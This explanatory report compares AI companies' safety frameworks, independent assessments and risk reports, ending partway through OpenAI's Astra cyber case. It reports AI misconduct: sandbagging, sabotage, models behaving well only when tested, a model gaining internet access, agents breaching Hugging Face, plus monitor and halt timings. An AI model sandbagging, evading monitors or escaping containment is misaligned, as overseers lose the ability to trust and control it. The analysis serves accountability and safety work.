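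The clearest case of a harm without a safeguard is the disruption Anthropic expects from very fast research. Its plan calls for protecting the model and monitoring the people and systems around it, but does not address the speed of the research. OpenAI's framework has the same gap at its High level for self-improvement. The gap is smaller for sabotage by a misaligned model. Anthropic describes suitable barriers and uses some of them, but its policy commits it only to reporting on them. OpenAI has not yet specified safeguards for its research categories, which include self-copying models and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's policy sets no threshold for cyberattacks.

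Safeguards without a stated harm are harder to spot because they sound reassuring. OpenAI's security controls would make model theft harder, but its framework doesn't identify a particular thief or what that thief would do with the model. Anthropic's unnamed "noteworthy" controls have the same problem. xAI gives a number for its dishonesty score but doesn't describe a harm scenario. Each company could fix this in a few sentences by naming the attacker or failure it has in mind and the step the measure is supposed to prevent.

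## What have independent assessments of the frameworks found?

Several outside groups have graded the companies' frameworks. The most detailed scores come from Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, an organisation that rates how AI companies manage risk. They assessed the twelve frameworks that companies published after the Seoul summit, and they explain each score with quotations and reasons, so readers can see exactly where they disagree.

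### How the scoring works

Stelling and colleagues score twelve frameworks on 65 criteria, which they derived from Campos and colleagues' proposed scheme of paired risk and control indicators. The criteria fall under four headings, each worth a quarter of the total score: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them with safeguards, and governance, which covers who makes decisions and who checks them.

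Each score is 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. A framework that never mentions the subject gets 0%, and one that barely acknowledges it gets 10%. A score of 25% means limited information, and 50% means a structured approach with important gaps. The steps are smaller at the ends of the scale because distinguishing no mention from a passing one matters more than making fine distinctions in the middle.

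A company that writes "we will" scores higher than one that writes "we may consider", because a framework should settle what the company will do before the danger arises, while other people can still object. On some criteria, an outside audit can make up for tentative wording, since an auditor can check what the company does. G42, a technology company from the United Arab Emirates, scores 90% for external audit because it commits to one every year, while Google DeepMind scores 10% for saying that it might involve outside experts.

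A hedged commitment can score as well as a firm one. Four companies, including OpenAI and xAI, share the top score of 50% on whether they would stop work if their safeguards fell short. OpenAI promises to halt development at the Critical level, while xAI says only that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" in some circumstances. Stelling and colleagues call xAI's wording heavily hedged, but they also give the company credit for its limit on answers to restricted questions, which works as a condition for release. A reader who cares mainly about firm promises would score OpenAI higher than xAI.

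Anthropic has the highest total, at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%, G42 at 24%, Meta at 21% and Google DeepMind at 20%. Microsoft and Amazon each get 18%, and xAI and NVIDIA each get 16%. The lowest totals are 11% for Magic, which builds coding models, 10% for the South Korean internet company Naver and 8% for Cohere. The median is 18%.

The criteria describe what aviation, nuclear power and similar industries do after decades of practice, and Stelling and colleagues call them aspirational, so a low percentage does not necessarily mean a company has failed. A more informative figure is the 54% that an imaginary company would score if it copied the best provision any of the twelve had adopted on each criterion. That is three times the median, and all of those provisions have already been published. The 54% is a little generous, though, because on 16 of the 65 criteria the best score belongs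 to a company outside the five leading developers. Stelling and colleagues point out that such companies may find ambitious promises easier to publish because they face less pressure to carry them out.

### Where the chain breaks

The imaginary company that copied from its peers would score 75% on governance but only 39% on analysing and evaluating risk, a category that includes most of the links between a harm and its safeguard. The table lists the criteria that matter most for traceability.

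| What the criterion asks for | Highest score | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Risk models that explain how each harm comes about | Meta, 41% | xAI 31%, the rest 4–29% |
| A risk tolerance with a probability attached | OpenAI, Meta and Magic, 10% | 0% |
| Measurable risk thresholds | Anthropic, OpenAI, Amazon and Magic, 25% | 0–10% |
| Measurable targets for security against theft | Google DeepMind, 50% | Anthropic 10%, the rest 0% |
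| Measurable targets for deployment safeguards | Anthropic and OpenAI, 10% | 0% |
| Evidence that deployment safeguards meet their targets | Six companies, 25% | 0–10% |
| Reasons to think that paired thresholds keep risk within tolerance | Google DeepMind, 50% | 0–25% |

The score for risk models has three parts: whether the company publishes them (40%), how it builds them (40%), and whether outsiders validate them (20%). Meta and xAI both get 50% for publication, but Meta scores 39% for method and xAI 2%, because Meta explains how it works backwards from outcomes. One of its scenarios is a fully automated attack on a company network with up-to-date software and multi-factor login, for much less than such a service costs on the black market. Meta matches this scenario to the ability to solve complex hacking challenges as reliably as a professional. The price comparison is useful because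 it gives testers something to measure the model against.

xAI does better than Meta on validation, with 50% against 25%. It names four outside bodies that helped it identify the steps in making a biological or chemical weapon, including RAND and the US standards institute NIST. It offers nothing similar for loss of control, where it writes that exact scenarios are "speculative and difficult to precisely specify". Stelling and colleagues reply that a company still has to model such risks if it wants to manage them.

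OpenAI gets only 18% for risk models, a criterion that gives companies credit for publishing their risk models and methods. OpenAI publishes little of either, though it tracks a category only if there is a plausible route to severe harm. According to the extracts that METR collected, it maintains a threat model for each tracked category and has an internal advisory group approve it. OpenAI's staff may therefore be able to trace a safeguard to a harm much better than its readers can.

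No company comes close to stating a full risk tolerance. OpenAI and xAI both say how many deaths or dollars in damage would make a harm severe, but neither says how likely such a harm must be to become unacceptable. xAI refers only to a "non-trivial risk".

#### Targets for safeguards

One qualification applies to the finding that no company scores above 10% on measurable targets for deployment safeguards (those that stop people from misusing a released model). Stelling and colleagues give a jailbreak success rate below 1% and a refusal rate above 99% as examples of such targets. xAI scores 0%, even though it seems to set the same kind of target. Its limit of fewer than 1 answer in 20 restricted questions is equivalent to a refusal rate above 95%.

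Stelling and colleagues treat xAI's limit as a risk indicator, and withholding the model as the matching response. They object that xAI seems to use one figure to measure both how dangerous the model is and how well its safeguards work. The objection is reasonable, because a low answer rate could mean that the filters are strong or that the model would rarely answer even without them. Still, one company out of twelve can fairly be said to have published a measurable target that its safeguards help it meet. xAI does not justify the 5% limit, which counts against it under the criterion on paired thresholds, where it scores 10%.

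Google DeepMind scores highest on the same criterion, at 50%, mainly because it explains its security levels. For example, it argues that someone with unrestricted access to a model that speeds up AI research could go on to build more powerful models, and that this calls for stronger protection against theft. This reasoning links a harm to a safeguard, as it should, but doesn't show how much risk would remain. OpenAI and Meta score 25%, and Anthropic, which ranks first overall, scores 10%.

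Part of the problem is that Anthropic and OpenAI both reserve the right to relax their safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous model without equivalent ones. Safeguards that depend on what competitors do can keep risk below a fixed level only by coincidence.

#### Why the total is a poor guide

A company can score well overall and still leave these gaps because the criteria carry very different weights. When the published weights are multiplied together, measurable targets for deployment safeguards account for about 0.9% of the total score, and a board committee that oversees risk accounts for 2.5%. If OpenAI published a complete set of targets for its filters, its score would rise from 33% to about 34%.

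Stelling and colleagues set out to measure risk management as a whole, so this isn't a mistake. But readers who want to know whether the safeguards address the harms can look at the rows in the table and mostly ignore the total.

Copying from peers would not fix the weakest rows either, as the best available score for deployment targets is 10%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies could close the gap in governance by adopting existing practices, because banks and power stations have had risk committees for a long time, but that the methods needed to close the gap in risk analysis may not exist yet. That seems about half right. xAI's limit suggests that companies can already set a number, but nobody yet knows how to show convincingly that the number keeps a harm within tolerance.

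### xAI and Amazon: opposite faults

xAI scores 22% for identifying risks and 5% for treating them. Most of the first figure comes from the published steps to a weapon and the outside experts who helped with them. To see where the second comes from, it helps to split treatment into its parts.

Half of the treatment score depends on the safeguards. xAI gets 0% for security against theft, because it says it has implemented appropriate standards but describes none of them. It gets 19% for its briefly described safeguards against misuse and 0% for safeguards against loss of control. The other half depends on whether the company keeps checking its models and safeguards over time, and xAI gets 3% for this.

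The contrast is real, but the way the criteria are grouped exaggerates it slightly, because xAI's most concrete provision, the answer-rate limit, counts towards risk analysis (where xAI scores a respectable 21%) and not towards treatment.

Amazon, by contrast, has the highest score for security against theft, 74%, but scores 11% for risk models. Its framework spends nearly three pages on specific security measures, including named encryption standards and the use of formal methods (mathematical proofs that software behaves as specified) for some critical components. It describes abilities that would concern the company, such as helping a non-expert produce and use a weapon, but does not set out the steps by which this would happen.

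Amazon's framework describes in detail how the company protects its models from theft, but says little about what a thief would do with one. xAI's framework identifies where someone making a weapon would need help, but readers can't tell from it how well the model is protected. The two companies' total scores, 18% and 16%, don't show this difference.

### How far to trust the scores

The most important limit, which Stelling and colleagues acknowledge, is that they score whether a commitment is present, not how good it is. A company could get credit for clearly defining a capability threshold but set it so high that a dangerous model would not reach it. It could also commit to an outside audit and hire an auditor who knows little about AI. A high score is a reason to examine a safeguard more closely, but it is little evidence that the safeguard works.

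Stelling and colleagues also take the documents at face value, so a company with strong private practices and a thin framework will score too low, and one that breaks its promises will score too high. They give xAI as an example of a broken promise, because it released its Grok 4 model without a model card (a document describing a model and its test results) after committing to share such results. They defend their approach by arguing that a framework is meant to tell outsiders what the company does, so a thin one fails at that even if the staff are careful. This is a good reason to use the scores as a measure of accountability, but it wouldn't justify using them to rank companies by safety.

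The scores for Anthropic refer to version 2.2 of its policy, from May 2025. Anthropic rewrote the policy's structure and its commitments to pause in version 3, so its lead and its weak score on paired thresholds may not apply to the new version. The scores for Google DeepMind are also one version out of date, while those for OpenAI still describe its current framework.

SaferAI also helped write G42's framework, which came third. Stelling and colleagues disclose this several times. The main worry is that a framework written with SaferAI's help will use the concepts SaferAI looks for, more than that the assessors favoured a client. This is especially so because Campos, who led the work behind the criteria, also co-authored the assessment. The overlap has little effect on the main findings. Without G42, the range stays at 8% to 34% and the median at 18%. The 54% would fall somewhat, since G42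 has the top score on criteria including its risk committee and external audits. G42 gets just 15% for risk models, so its connection to SaferAI did not help it much on traceability.

The scores depend on judgement. One researcher first scored three of the four headings and a second scored governance, then two others reviewed everything until few disagreements remained. This makes the scores consistent with each other, but separate teams did not score the frameworks blind and compare results, so differences of a few points between companies mean very little.

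### Does OpenAI's framework demand anything?

*The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) examines how strongly that framework binds the people who run OpenAI. It uses affordance theory, which looks at how objects make actions easier or harder. For example, a locked door keeps out anyone without a key, while a "keep out" sign only discourages them from entering.

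One independent assessment sorts the provisions of OpenAI's framework by strength. From weakest to strongest, a provision can allow, encourage, request or demand an action. Other provisions discourage or refuse an action. Demands and refusals are the only provisions that nobody can work around.

They first compared the framework with the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue that sorts more than 1,600 risks from the literature into 24 categories. OpenAI's framework calls for some evaluation in three categories: cyberattacks and weapons, dangerous capabilities, and failures of governance (because self-improving AI might advance faster than OpenAI can oversee it). In another three, it calls for research but not systematic evaluation. In the remaining 18, it only allows evaluation. Coverage is partial even within a category, since the framework doesn't call for evaluating whether AI can help with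 lethal autonomous weapons or high-yield explosives.

This measures breadth, and it is a bit unfair to OpenAI. The 18 categories include unfair discrimination, loss of privacy and environmental harm, which OpenAI did not design this framework to cover. Coggins and colleagues acknowledge that OpenAI tested its o3 model for bias and false statements outside the framework. A framework limited to three harms could still be fully traceable for those three.

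The more damaging finding is that OpenAI's leadership, meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, can overrule the Safety Advisory Group that recommends safeguards. The leadership appoints the group and can reject its recommendations or decide without its participation. A board committee can reverse a decision, but the framework doesn't oblige it to. Coggins and colleagues conclude that the framework requests several precautions but requires none.

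Some of their readings are unconvincing. They find that the framework "encourages" OpenAI to release models with a medium level of dangerous capability, because OpenAI removed the labels "low" and "medium" after finding that the labels played no part in its work. Dropping unused labels seems closer to allowing such releases than to encouraging them. They also doubt the board committee's independence because the chief executive co-led it, but they cite a 2024 announcement, which is weak evidence of who led the committee when they published in September 2025.

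#### Could any voluntary document pass?

One objection to Coggins and colleagues' assessment is that no voluntary document could pass their test. They invite this objection by stressing that OpenAI's framework is "materially nothing more than a PDF file". If that is why the framework demands nothing, then every company policy would fail for the same reason, even one with flawless rules, and the finding would not be specific to OpenAI.

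Their own results don't fit this argument. They also find that the framework "refuses" any attempt by the advisory group to block a leadership decision, and on their scale a refusal is as strong as a demand. If a document can refuse the group a veto, it could also demand that the leadership get the group's consent.

It is more useful to assume that the company will follow its framework and ask what the framework still allows. A voluntary framework could pass that test. For example, OpenAI's could prohibit releasing a model at the High level until the advisory group agrees that the safeguards are sufficient, and allow only the full board to make an exception. Under the actual framework, OpenAI does not deploy such models until it has sufficiently minimised the risk, but its leadership decides what is sufficient and may overrule the advisers it appointed.

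The objection therefore holds against the remark about the PDF file but not against the finding about overrides. That finding also matters for traceability, because even if OpenAI's staff matched a safeguard to every step of an attack, the leadership could release the model without those safeguards and still be following the framework.

Stelling and colleagues rated the same arrangements more favorably. They gave OpenAI 90% for having an advisory group and 90% for its board committee, and counted the override only under a separate criterion about challenging management, where OpenAI got 50%. Adding up provisions this way gives a company credit for each body it sets up. Coggins and colleagues looked at how the bodies relate to each other, so the override clause alone was enough to change their assessment.

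### Grades, checklists and why the rankings differ

The newest edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) was published in July and uses evidence up to June 3, so it includes the versions of Anthropic's policy that Stelling and colleagues did not cover. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology. Its index assesses nine companies, including four without a published framework, on 37 indicators in six domains, only one of which is safety frameworks. Seven experts review the evidence and grade each domain from A to F, deciding for themselves how to weight the indicators. The institute publishes the average grades but keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't see how much the experts disagreed.

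| Company | Stelling and colleagues: total | Stelling and colleagues: risk models | Future of Life Institute: frameworks | Future of Life Institute: overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 29% | B- | C+ |
| OpenAI | 33% | 18% | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 13% | C | C |
| Meta | 21% | 41% | C- | D+ |
| xAI | 16% | 31% | D | F |

The two rankings of frameworks differ only in the order of Google DeepMind and Meta, which are one percentage point apart in one of them. AI Lab Watch, a scorecard that Stelling and colleagues cite, puts them much further apart, with Google DeepMind at 20% and Meta at 5%. Stelling and colleagues explain that they count only what a framework commits the company to, while other assessors also count things like safety research and model cards. This helps Meta, whose framework has explicit risk models and plans for monitoring released models, and hurts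 Google DeepMind, whose framework uses phrases like "may be updated if deemed necessary".

The companies rank in a completely different order on risk models, with Meta first and xAI second. These two explained most clearly how the harms would happen, but other companies had the best frameworks overall.

The Future of Life Institute's framework grades also reflect factors outside the frameworks. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have not published a framework, yet both get a D-, one step below xAI, which has. The institute explains that the two companies' ratings largely reflect Chinese regulation. Including regulation may be a sensible way to judge how safe a company is likely to be, but the resulting grades can't be used to determine whether a particular safeguard addresses a particular harm.

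METR counts which of nine common elements appear in each of the twelve frameworks, with extracts, but does not grade them. All twelve include deployment safeguards, eleven include security for model weights, nine include capability thresholds, and eight set conditions for halting development. METR introduced the idea of such policies in 2023, so it is not a detached observer, but a count leaves little room for favouritism.

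A framework can cover a topic without describing it in detail. METR lists xAI among the eleven companies whose frameworks cover the security of model weights, but Stelling and colleagues give xAI 0% for its description of that security. Both are right, because xAI addresses the subject but gives no details. All twelve companies also promise deployment safeguards, but Stelling and colleagues found hardly any measurable targets for them.

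The assessors who judge the frameworks agree on more than their rankings suggest. The Future of Life Institute's experts want Anthropic to replace qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk, and want OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta to make theirs measurable. Stelling and colleagues likewise gave low scores for measurable thresholds. The experts also recommend that OpenAI remove its leadership's power to override the advisory group, a power that Coggins and colleagues also singled out. The weakest area is similar in both of the broad assessments. Stelling and colleagues gave safeguards against loss of control a median score of 6%, and no company scored above D+ for existential safety in the institute's index.

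Assessors using quite different methods found that these frameworks lack numerical targets for their filters. This shared finding is more reliable than any of the rankings because checking for a target is mostly a matter of reading the framework, while ranking Meta's framework against Google DeepMind's depends on how much weight someone gives to a threat scenario or a research paper.

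## Do risk reports and safety cases supply what the frameworks leave out?

The missing targets would matter less if companies explained, for each model, how its safeguards keep each harm unlikely. During 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both moved towards documents of this kind. They promise to make this case once the model exists, using whatever tests and safeguards they have by then, whereas the older frameworks fix the safeguards in advance.

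Engineers call such an argument a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The writer starts with a main claim, breaks it into smaller claims and attaches evidence to each. In the invented ransomware example, the main claim might be that losses stay below $25 million a year. It would depend on two smaller claims: that the filter stops at least 62.5% of attempts even when gangs reword their requests, and that no gang can steal the model. If a test shows that the filter stops only half of attempts, readers can see which smaller claim has failed and that the main claim fails as a result.

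### From safety levels to written cases

Anthropic adopted risk reports partly because its threshold for automating AI research had become hard to use. Its earlier policy required a written case about misalignment once a model crossed that threshold. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but admitted that a crossing was getting harder to rule out and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like. It published a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway, as it had promised when it launched the previous model.

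Anthropic published risk reports before its policy made them a regular duty. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) put the sabotage risk from the company's summer 2025 models at "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic published the report with an internal review and another by METR. Version 3 of the policy, released two weeks after the Opus 4.6 report, required risk reports regularly and extended them to threats other than sabotage. In *From Risk Framework to Public Claim*, Samadi (2026) describes the result as a shift from a labelled safety level to a written case. Samadi notes that Google DeepMind also calls for a safety case when a model reaches one of the company's critical capability levels.

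The contents that Anthropic requires of a risk report match most of the chain from harm to residual risk.

| Link | What a risk report must contain |
|---|---|
| Harm, actor and route | The threat models, and the criteria for choosing them |
| Capability | Test results and other evidence for each model covered |
| Threshold | Whether Anthropic believes a model has crossed it |
| Safeguard | The measures in place for security, deployment and alignment |
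| Test | A "discussion of their effectiveness" |
| Residual risk | The absolute risk left for each threat after safeguards |

This is much more than most frameworks offer. Anthropic has to assess the residual risk in absolute terms, so it can't call a dangerous model acceptable just because its competitors' models are equally dangerous. To rely on that comparison for a major decision, it must add an analysis of its competitors and get approval from both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. Otherwise, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy approve the report.

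The entry for tests is the loosest, since a discussion of effectiveness need not include a measurement. No entry covers risk tolerance. Anthropic must instead explain whether the benefits justify the risks it has identified, so the acceptable level of risk can rise with the benefits it expects.

### One threat model, from statement to conclusion

Anthropic's second full risk report appeared in August 2026 and describes the company's models as of July 15. The section on misalignment in high-stakes settings is the closest thing in the 186-page report to a formal safety case. It covers the harm specified in Anthropic's policy, which is sabotage by an AI system that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic lists specific pathways that could lead to this harm, names the models it considers most relevant (Mythos 5 and an unreleased "Model 2"), and then presents its argument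 as eight claims.

| Claim | Subject | Anthropic's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models have strong abilities to act covertly | Unlikely |
| 2 | Expected harm from misalignment already known to staff | Low |
| 3 | Severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere and that staff have missed | Very unlikely |
| 4 | Expected harm from severe misalignment that appears only in some contexts and that staff have missed | Low |
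| 5 | Safeguards would prevent a catastrophe from the kinds in claims 2 and 4 | Likely |
| 6 | Safeguards would prevent a catastrophe from the kind in claim 3 | Somewhat likely |
| 7 | The threat modelling is sufficient | Yes |
| 8 | Risk from misalignment that someone engineers on purpose | Low |

The table shows what each safeguard is for. Claim 5, for example, distinguishes reversible harms, irreversible harms and "diffuse sandbagging", in which a model deliberately does slightly poor work across many tasks. The distinction matters because an alarm that sounds an hour late may be enough for a reversible harm but useless for an irreversible one. Company frameworks rarely go into this much detail.

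It also shows that the argument is weakest for a model that is misaligned everywhere without anyone having noticed. Anthropic thinks its safeguards would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe in that case, so its confidence depends mostly on claims 1 and 3, that such a model probably couldn't act covertly and probably doesn't exist.

#### What Anthropic measures and what it judges

The measurements in the argument come from tests of what the models can do, an assessment of their alignment, and evaluations of the automated system that monitors their use inside the company. Anthropic then has to judge what the results imply about untested behaviour.

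In Claim 3, for example, Anthropic gives four reasons to doubt that a severe misalignment has gone unnoticed. Its experience with earlier models and its alignment assessment each make this "unlikely". Its experience with adversarially designed training and its review of how it trained these models each make it "somewhat unlikely". Anthropic concludes from the four together that it is "very unlikely".

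Whether that step is justified depends on how independent the reasons are. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone starts with a 1 in 2 chance of hidden misalignment, and that each reason alone would lower it to 1 in 5. Four independent reasons would together lower it to about 1 in 257. If the same problem could make all four misleading, such as models recognising tests and behaving well during them, the chance could stay near 1 in 5. Anthropic lists this among the section's limitations, along with the possibility that models have stronger covert abilities than it believes.

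Claim 7 is almost entirely a judgement, since no test can show that a list of threats is long enough. Elsewhere in the section, Claude, Anthropic's own model, reviews the risk assessment. This may help catch errors in reasoning, but it is weak evidence about whether Claude can be trusted.

The final rating is a judgement too. Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from "very low" to "low", while acknowledging that the evidence could also support the old rating. When it introduced risk reports in February, it said they would "quantify risk", but readers can't tell from these two labels whether the risk has doubled or grown tenfold.

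#### What the public version leaves out

Anthropic's policy lets it redact material for legal reasons, to protect intellectual property, public safety or privacy, and for other reasons it doesn't list. Anthropic promises to disclose that each redaction exists and to try to give a brief reason. In its first risk report, from February 2026, one appendix appears in the table of contents only as "[Appendix redacted]". In a risk update on its Mythos Preview model two months later, Anthropic said it had removed text that could increase the risk of misuse, as well as commercially sensitive text that would benefit the public too little if published. An internal team of critics could read the full version.

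These are reasonable grounds, but redactions can remove evidence that readers need. In the August report, Anthropic withheld some examples relevant to how well its monitoring works. The outside reviewers who saw them were left with a lower opinion of the monitoring than the public version would suggest.

### Why METR agreed that the risk was low

Those reviewers were from METR. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and call their review "relatively lightweight" (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review but did neither, and METR says that none of its conclusions changed during Anthropic's checks.

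Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the low risk, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of the safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

If the evidence can't rule out a hidden misalignment, claim 3 is much weaker than Anthropic suggests. If the monitoring is weaker than it looks, so are claims 5 and 6. If both are true, the argument depends mostly on claim 1, about what models can do covertly.

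An argument from limited ability can be sound, because a model that can't plan and hide a long act of sabotage won't carry one out, however bad its aims. In its policy, Anthropic expects early cases of this kind to "rely heavily on capability limitations". But such an argument gets weaker as models become more capable, while a good safeguard could keep working for several generations of models. And if the risk was low mainly because the models weren't capable enough, the low rating is poor evidence that the safeguards prevent harm.

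METR's agreement is therefore less reassuring than it sounds. Two groups rated the risk as low, but one doubted much of the other's reasoning. Their conclusion also can't be applied to the next model without checking again what that model can do.

#### More access, less to show

METR had far better access for its later *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, which drew on a private version of the risk report and extensive other non-public data. The reviewers again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in July, but they thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold by then.

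Readers can see much less of the evidence for this conclusion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which came out the same day, discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic did so to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR could still state its overall conclusions about risk, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have read it differently.

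Better access made METR's conclusion better informed but harder for others to check. The concern about competitors is legitimate, especially for evidence about how to automate AI research. A second reviewer with the same access might add more than publishing a slightly longer version.

Outside review also depends on who decides when it is needed. Anthropic's policy requires a full external review only if a report covers a model that has crossed the automated research threshold and the public version is so heavily redacted that readers can't assess its conclusions. Anthropic decides whether the first condition is met. Its executives, board or trust decide on the second, although at least 200 employees must receive the unredacted report and could object. The trust can also request a review, but Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it had not done so for the August report. METR's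 doubts about the early warning threshold show why it isn't safe to let the company's own judgement on such matters determine when outsiders review its reports.

The compulsory process, where it applies, has stronger terms than the October review. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic and may publish anything except confidential information. A company's right to veto a review would be inconsistent with these terms.

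### OpenAI's safety cases for training

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 28, 2026) applies the idea earlier, while a model is still in training. It proposes that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success). OpenAI published it during an eleven-day pause in its most advanced training. The pause began after a research model gained limited access to the internet.

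The timing requirement is valuable because a model can cause harm before its release, as OpenAI's agents showed when they breached Hugging Face in July. A safety case written for the launch would come too late to prevent such harm. But OpenAI describes safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and says its guidelines are early and likely to change. It also doubts that safety cases for AI can soon be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings unplanned complexity.

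The guidelines fall into three groups: technical safeguards, operational practices, and investigations of misalignment incidents. Only the third identifies a cause of harm, which is misalignment. The first two are categories of precaution that could cover almost any danger. Investigations also differ from the other two because they follow an incident and can stop only later ones, if staff learn what went wrong and change the training or the barriers.

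#### Safeguards at each stage

OpenAI followed in November with an account of how it manages risk from training to deployment. It now trains its frontier models without live internet access, has its strongest models test the containment continually, and requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before release. The table follows the account's three stages, and its third column lists the harms that the safeguards could plausibly address.

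| Stage | Safeguards | Harm they could address | What is unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Isolation from the internet, automatic stops, a central halt system | A model escapes its test environment and attacks outside systems | Which attacks, and how much damage is possible before the stop |
| Internal use | Alignment tests, close monitoring | A misaligned model misuses its access to the company's systems | Whether the main fear is sabotaged research, theft or something else |
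| Release | Protection against misuse and misalignment "at scale" | Customers use the model to do harm, or the model does harm itself | Which safeguard answers which kind of misuse |

The link is clearest at the research stage. Isolation from the internet blocks a specific step that models had already taken, and OpenAI can test the barrier by having capable models try to get out. If they really try and fail, that is good evidence that the barrier will hold against models of similar ability, but weaker evidence that it will hold against a more capable successor.

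OpenAI also gives a measurable target at this stage. Its halt system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order. Anyone with access could time this, so it is much more useful than a promise to respond quickly. Whether 35 seconds is fast enough depends on what the model could do in that time and how long it has been running before anyone gives the order.

The second delay may be much longer. In August, according to Constantin, OpenAI aimed for its new monitoring to raise an alert within 30 minutes of concerning activity. Thirty minutes is about 50 times as long as the halt takes, and staff would then need time to decide what to do. OpenAI has since arranged for jobs to stop automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet, which removes the human delay in that case. For other kinds of misbehaviour, readers would need to know the total time from the first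 harmful action to the halt.

Constantin also reports that the monitoring uses roughly 20% extra computing power. This figure shows that OpenAI is willing to commit computing power to the safeguard, but it does not measure how many harmful actions the monitors catch.

OpenAI's internal stage is less specific than Anthropic's equivalent. Both companies test alignment and monitor their models, but Anthropic names the kinds of sabotage it fears and makes a separate argument about each. An alignment test that looks for dishonesty towards users could miss a model that quietly weakens the training of its successor. Because OpenAI doesn't state the route to harm at this stage, readers can't tell whether it has chosen the right test.

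### What the new documents gain and lose

Risk reports tie safeguards to harms for existing models, which can reveal failures. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out that in August Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, which led it to retroactively worsen its rating for known chemical and biological weapons. Mowshowitz's commentary lists further disclosures, including unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources. A framework that promised classifiers and monitoring would have read the same whether or not these failures had occurred.

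The gap also exposes a weakness in risk reports and safety cases. An argument about residual risk is reliable only if it describes the safeguards accurately, and Anthropic's staff were wrong about one of theirs for eleven months. Someone reading the February report could have followed every step from the threat to the conclusion without finding the error.

A report also can't supply a harm that its authors never consider. Mowshowitz found that cyberattacks, which have no threshold in Anthropic's policy, were missing from the core threat models in the August report too. The blog post on the August report adds that Anthropic's best task-based tests for automated research have saturated, meaning the models score too high for the tests to distinguish between them. The rating stayed at "low", but Anthropic was noticeably less sure of it.

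Outsiders mainly lose a standard that they can hold the company to before it decides. Anthropic publishes its full reports every three to six months, not with each new model. It must publish an analysis at launch if a public model is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. For a model that only its staff use, it has up to 30 days to publish one after determining that the model could pose significantly greater risks. OpenAI's reviews come before each move to a new stage, which is better, but the company still judges its own argument without a published pass mark.

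Suppose tests in the ransomware case find that the filter stops 60% of attempts, leaving losses of $25.6 million a year. If the company had already published a tolerance of $25 million, it would have to improve the filter or explain why losses exceeded the limit. If it wrote its argument only after the tests, it could call $25.6 million "low". That might be right, since the losses are only slightly above $25 million, but nobody could show that the company had broken a promise.

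OpenAI's 2025 framework keeps more of this discipline, at least on paper, because it requires safeguards before releasing a High model and while developing a Critical one. Anthropic gave up its equivalent. One criticism reported in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) is that version 3 abandoned the company's unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when it couldn't give enough assurance about risk. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the change as necessary flexibility.

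Experience with the older policy gives some support to both sides. In October 2024, Anthropic reported that it had finished one round of evaluations three days after a three-month deadline. The lapse was trivial, but Anthropic could identify it only because the rule was definite. Anthropic also admitted that it had not designed some of its tests to provide a safety margin the policy called for, meant to cover a sixfold increase in scale, because its methods couldn't predict that far ahead with confidence. A policy loses little by dropping a number that nobody can measure. But companies can already measure a filter's block rate and the time needed to stop a model, and Anthropic's policy for risk reports doesn't require a target for either.

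## What happened when events tested the frameworks?

A framework mostly contains promises about models that don't exist yet, so nobody can fully check it until those models are built. In 2026, OpenAI built the first model to reach the top level of its framework, and other OpenAI models attacked another company during a test. Anthropic found it increasingly hard to tell whether a model had crossed one of its thresholds. xAI faced a simpler problem in 2025, when a model exceeded thresholds that the company had published in draft.

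### Astra and the Critical threshold

OpenAI's 2025 framework gave two ways for a model to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. The model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or it could plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a broad goal. OpenAI was concerned that someone acting alone could cause a catastrophe through military systems, industrial systems or OpenAI's own infrastructure. It promised to halt development at this level until it had specified adequate safeguards, but it listed none. It expected to update the framework before any of its models reached this level.

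On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra, a model it was preparing for release. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security controls and began monitoring everything the model did as an agent, including in training and tests. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said it would slow development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required.

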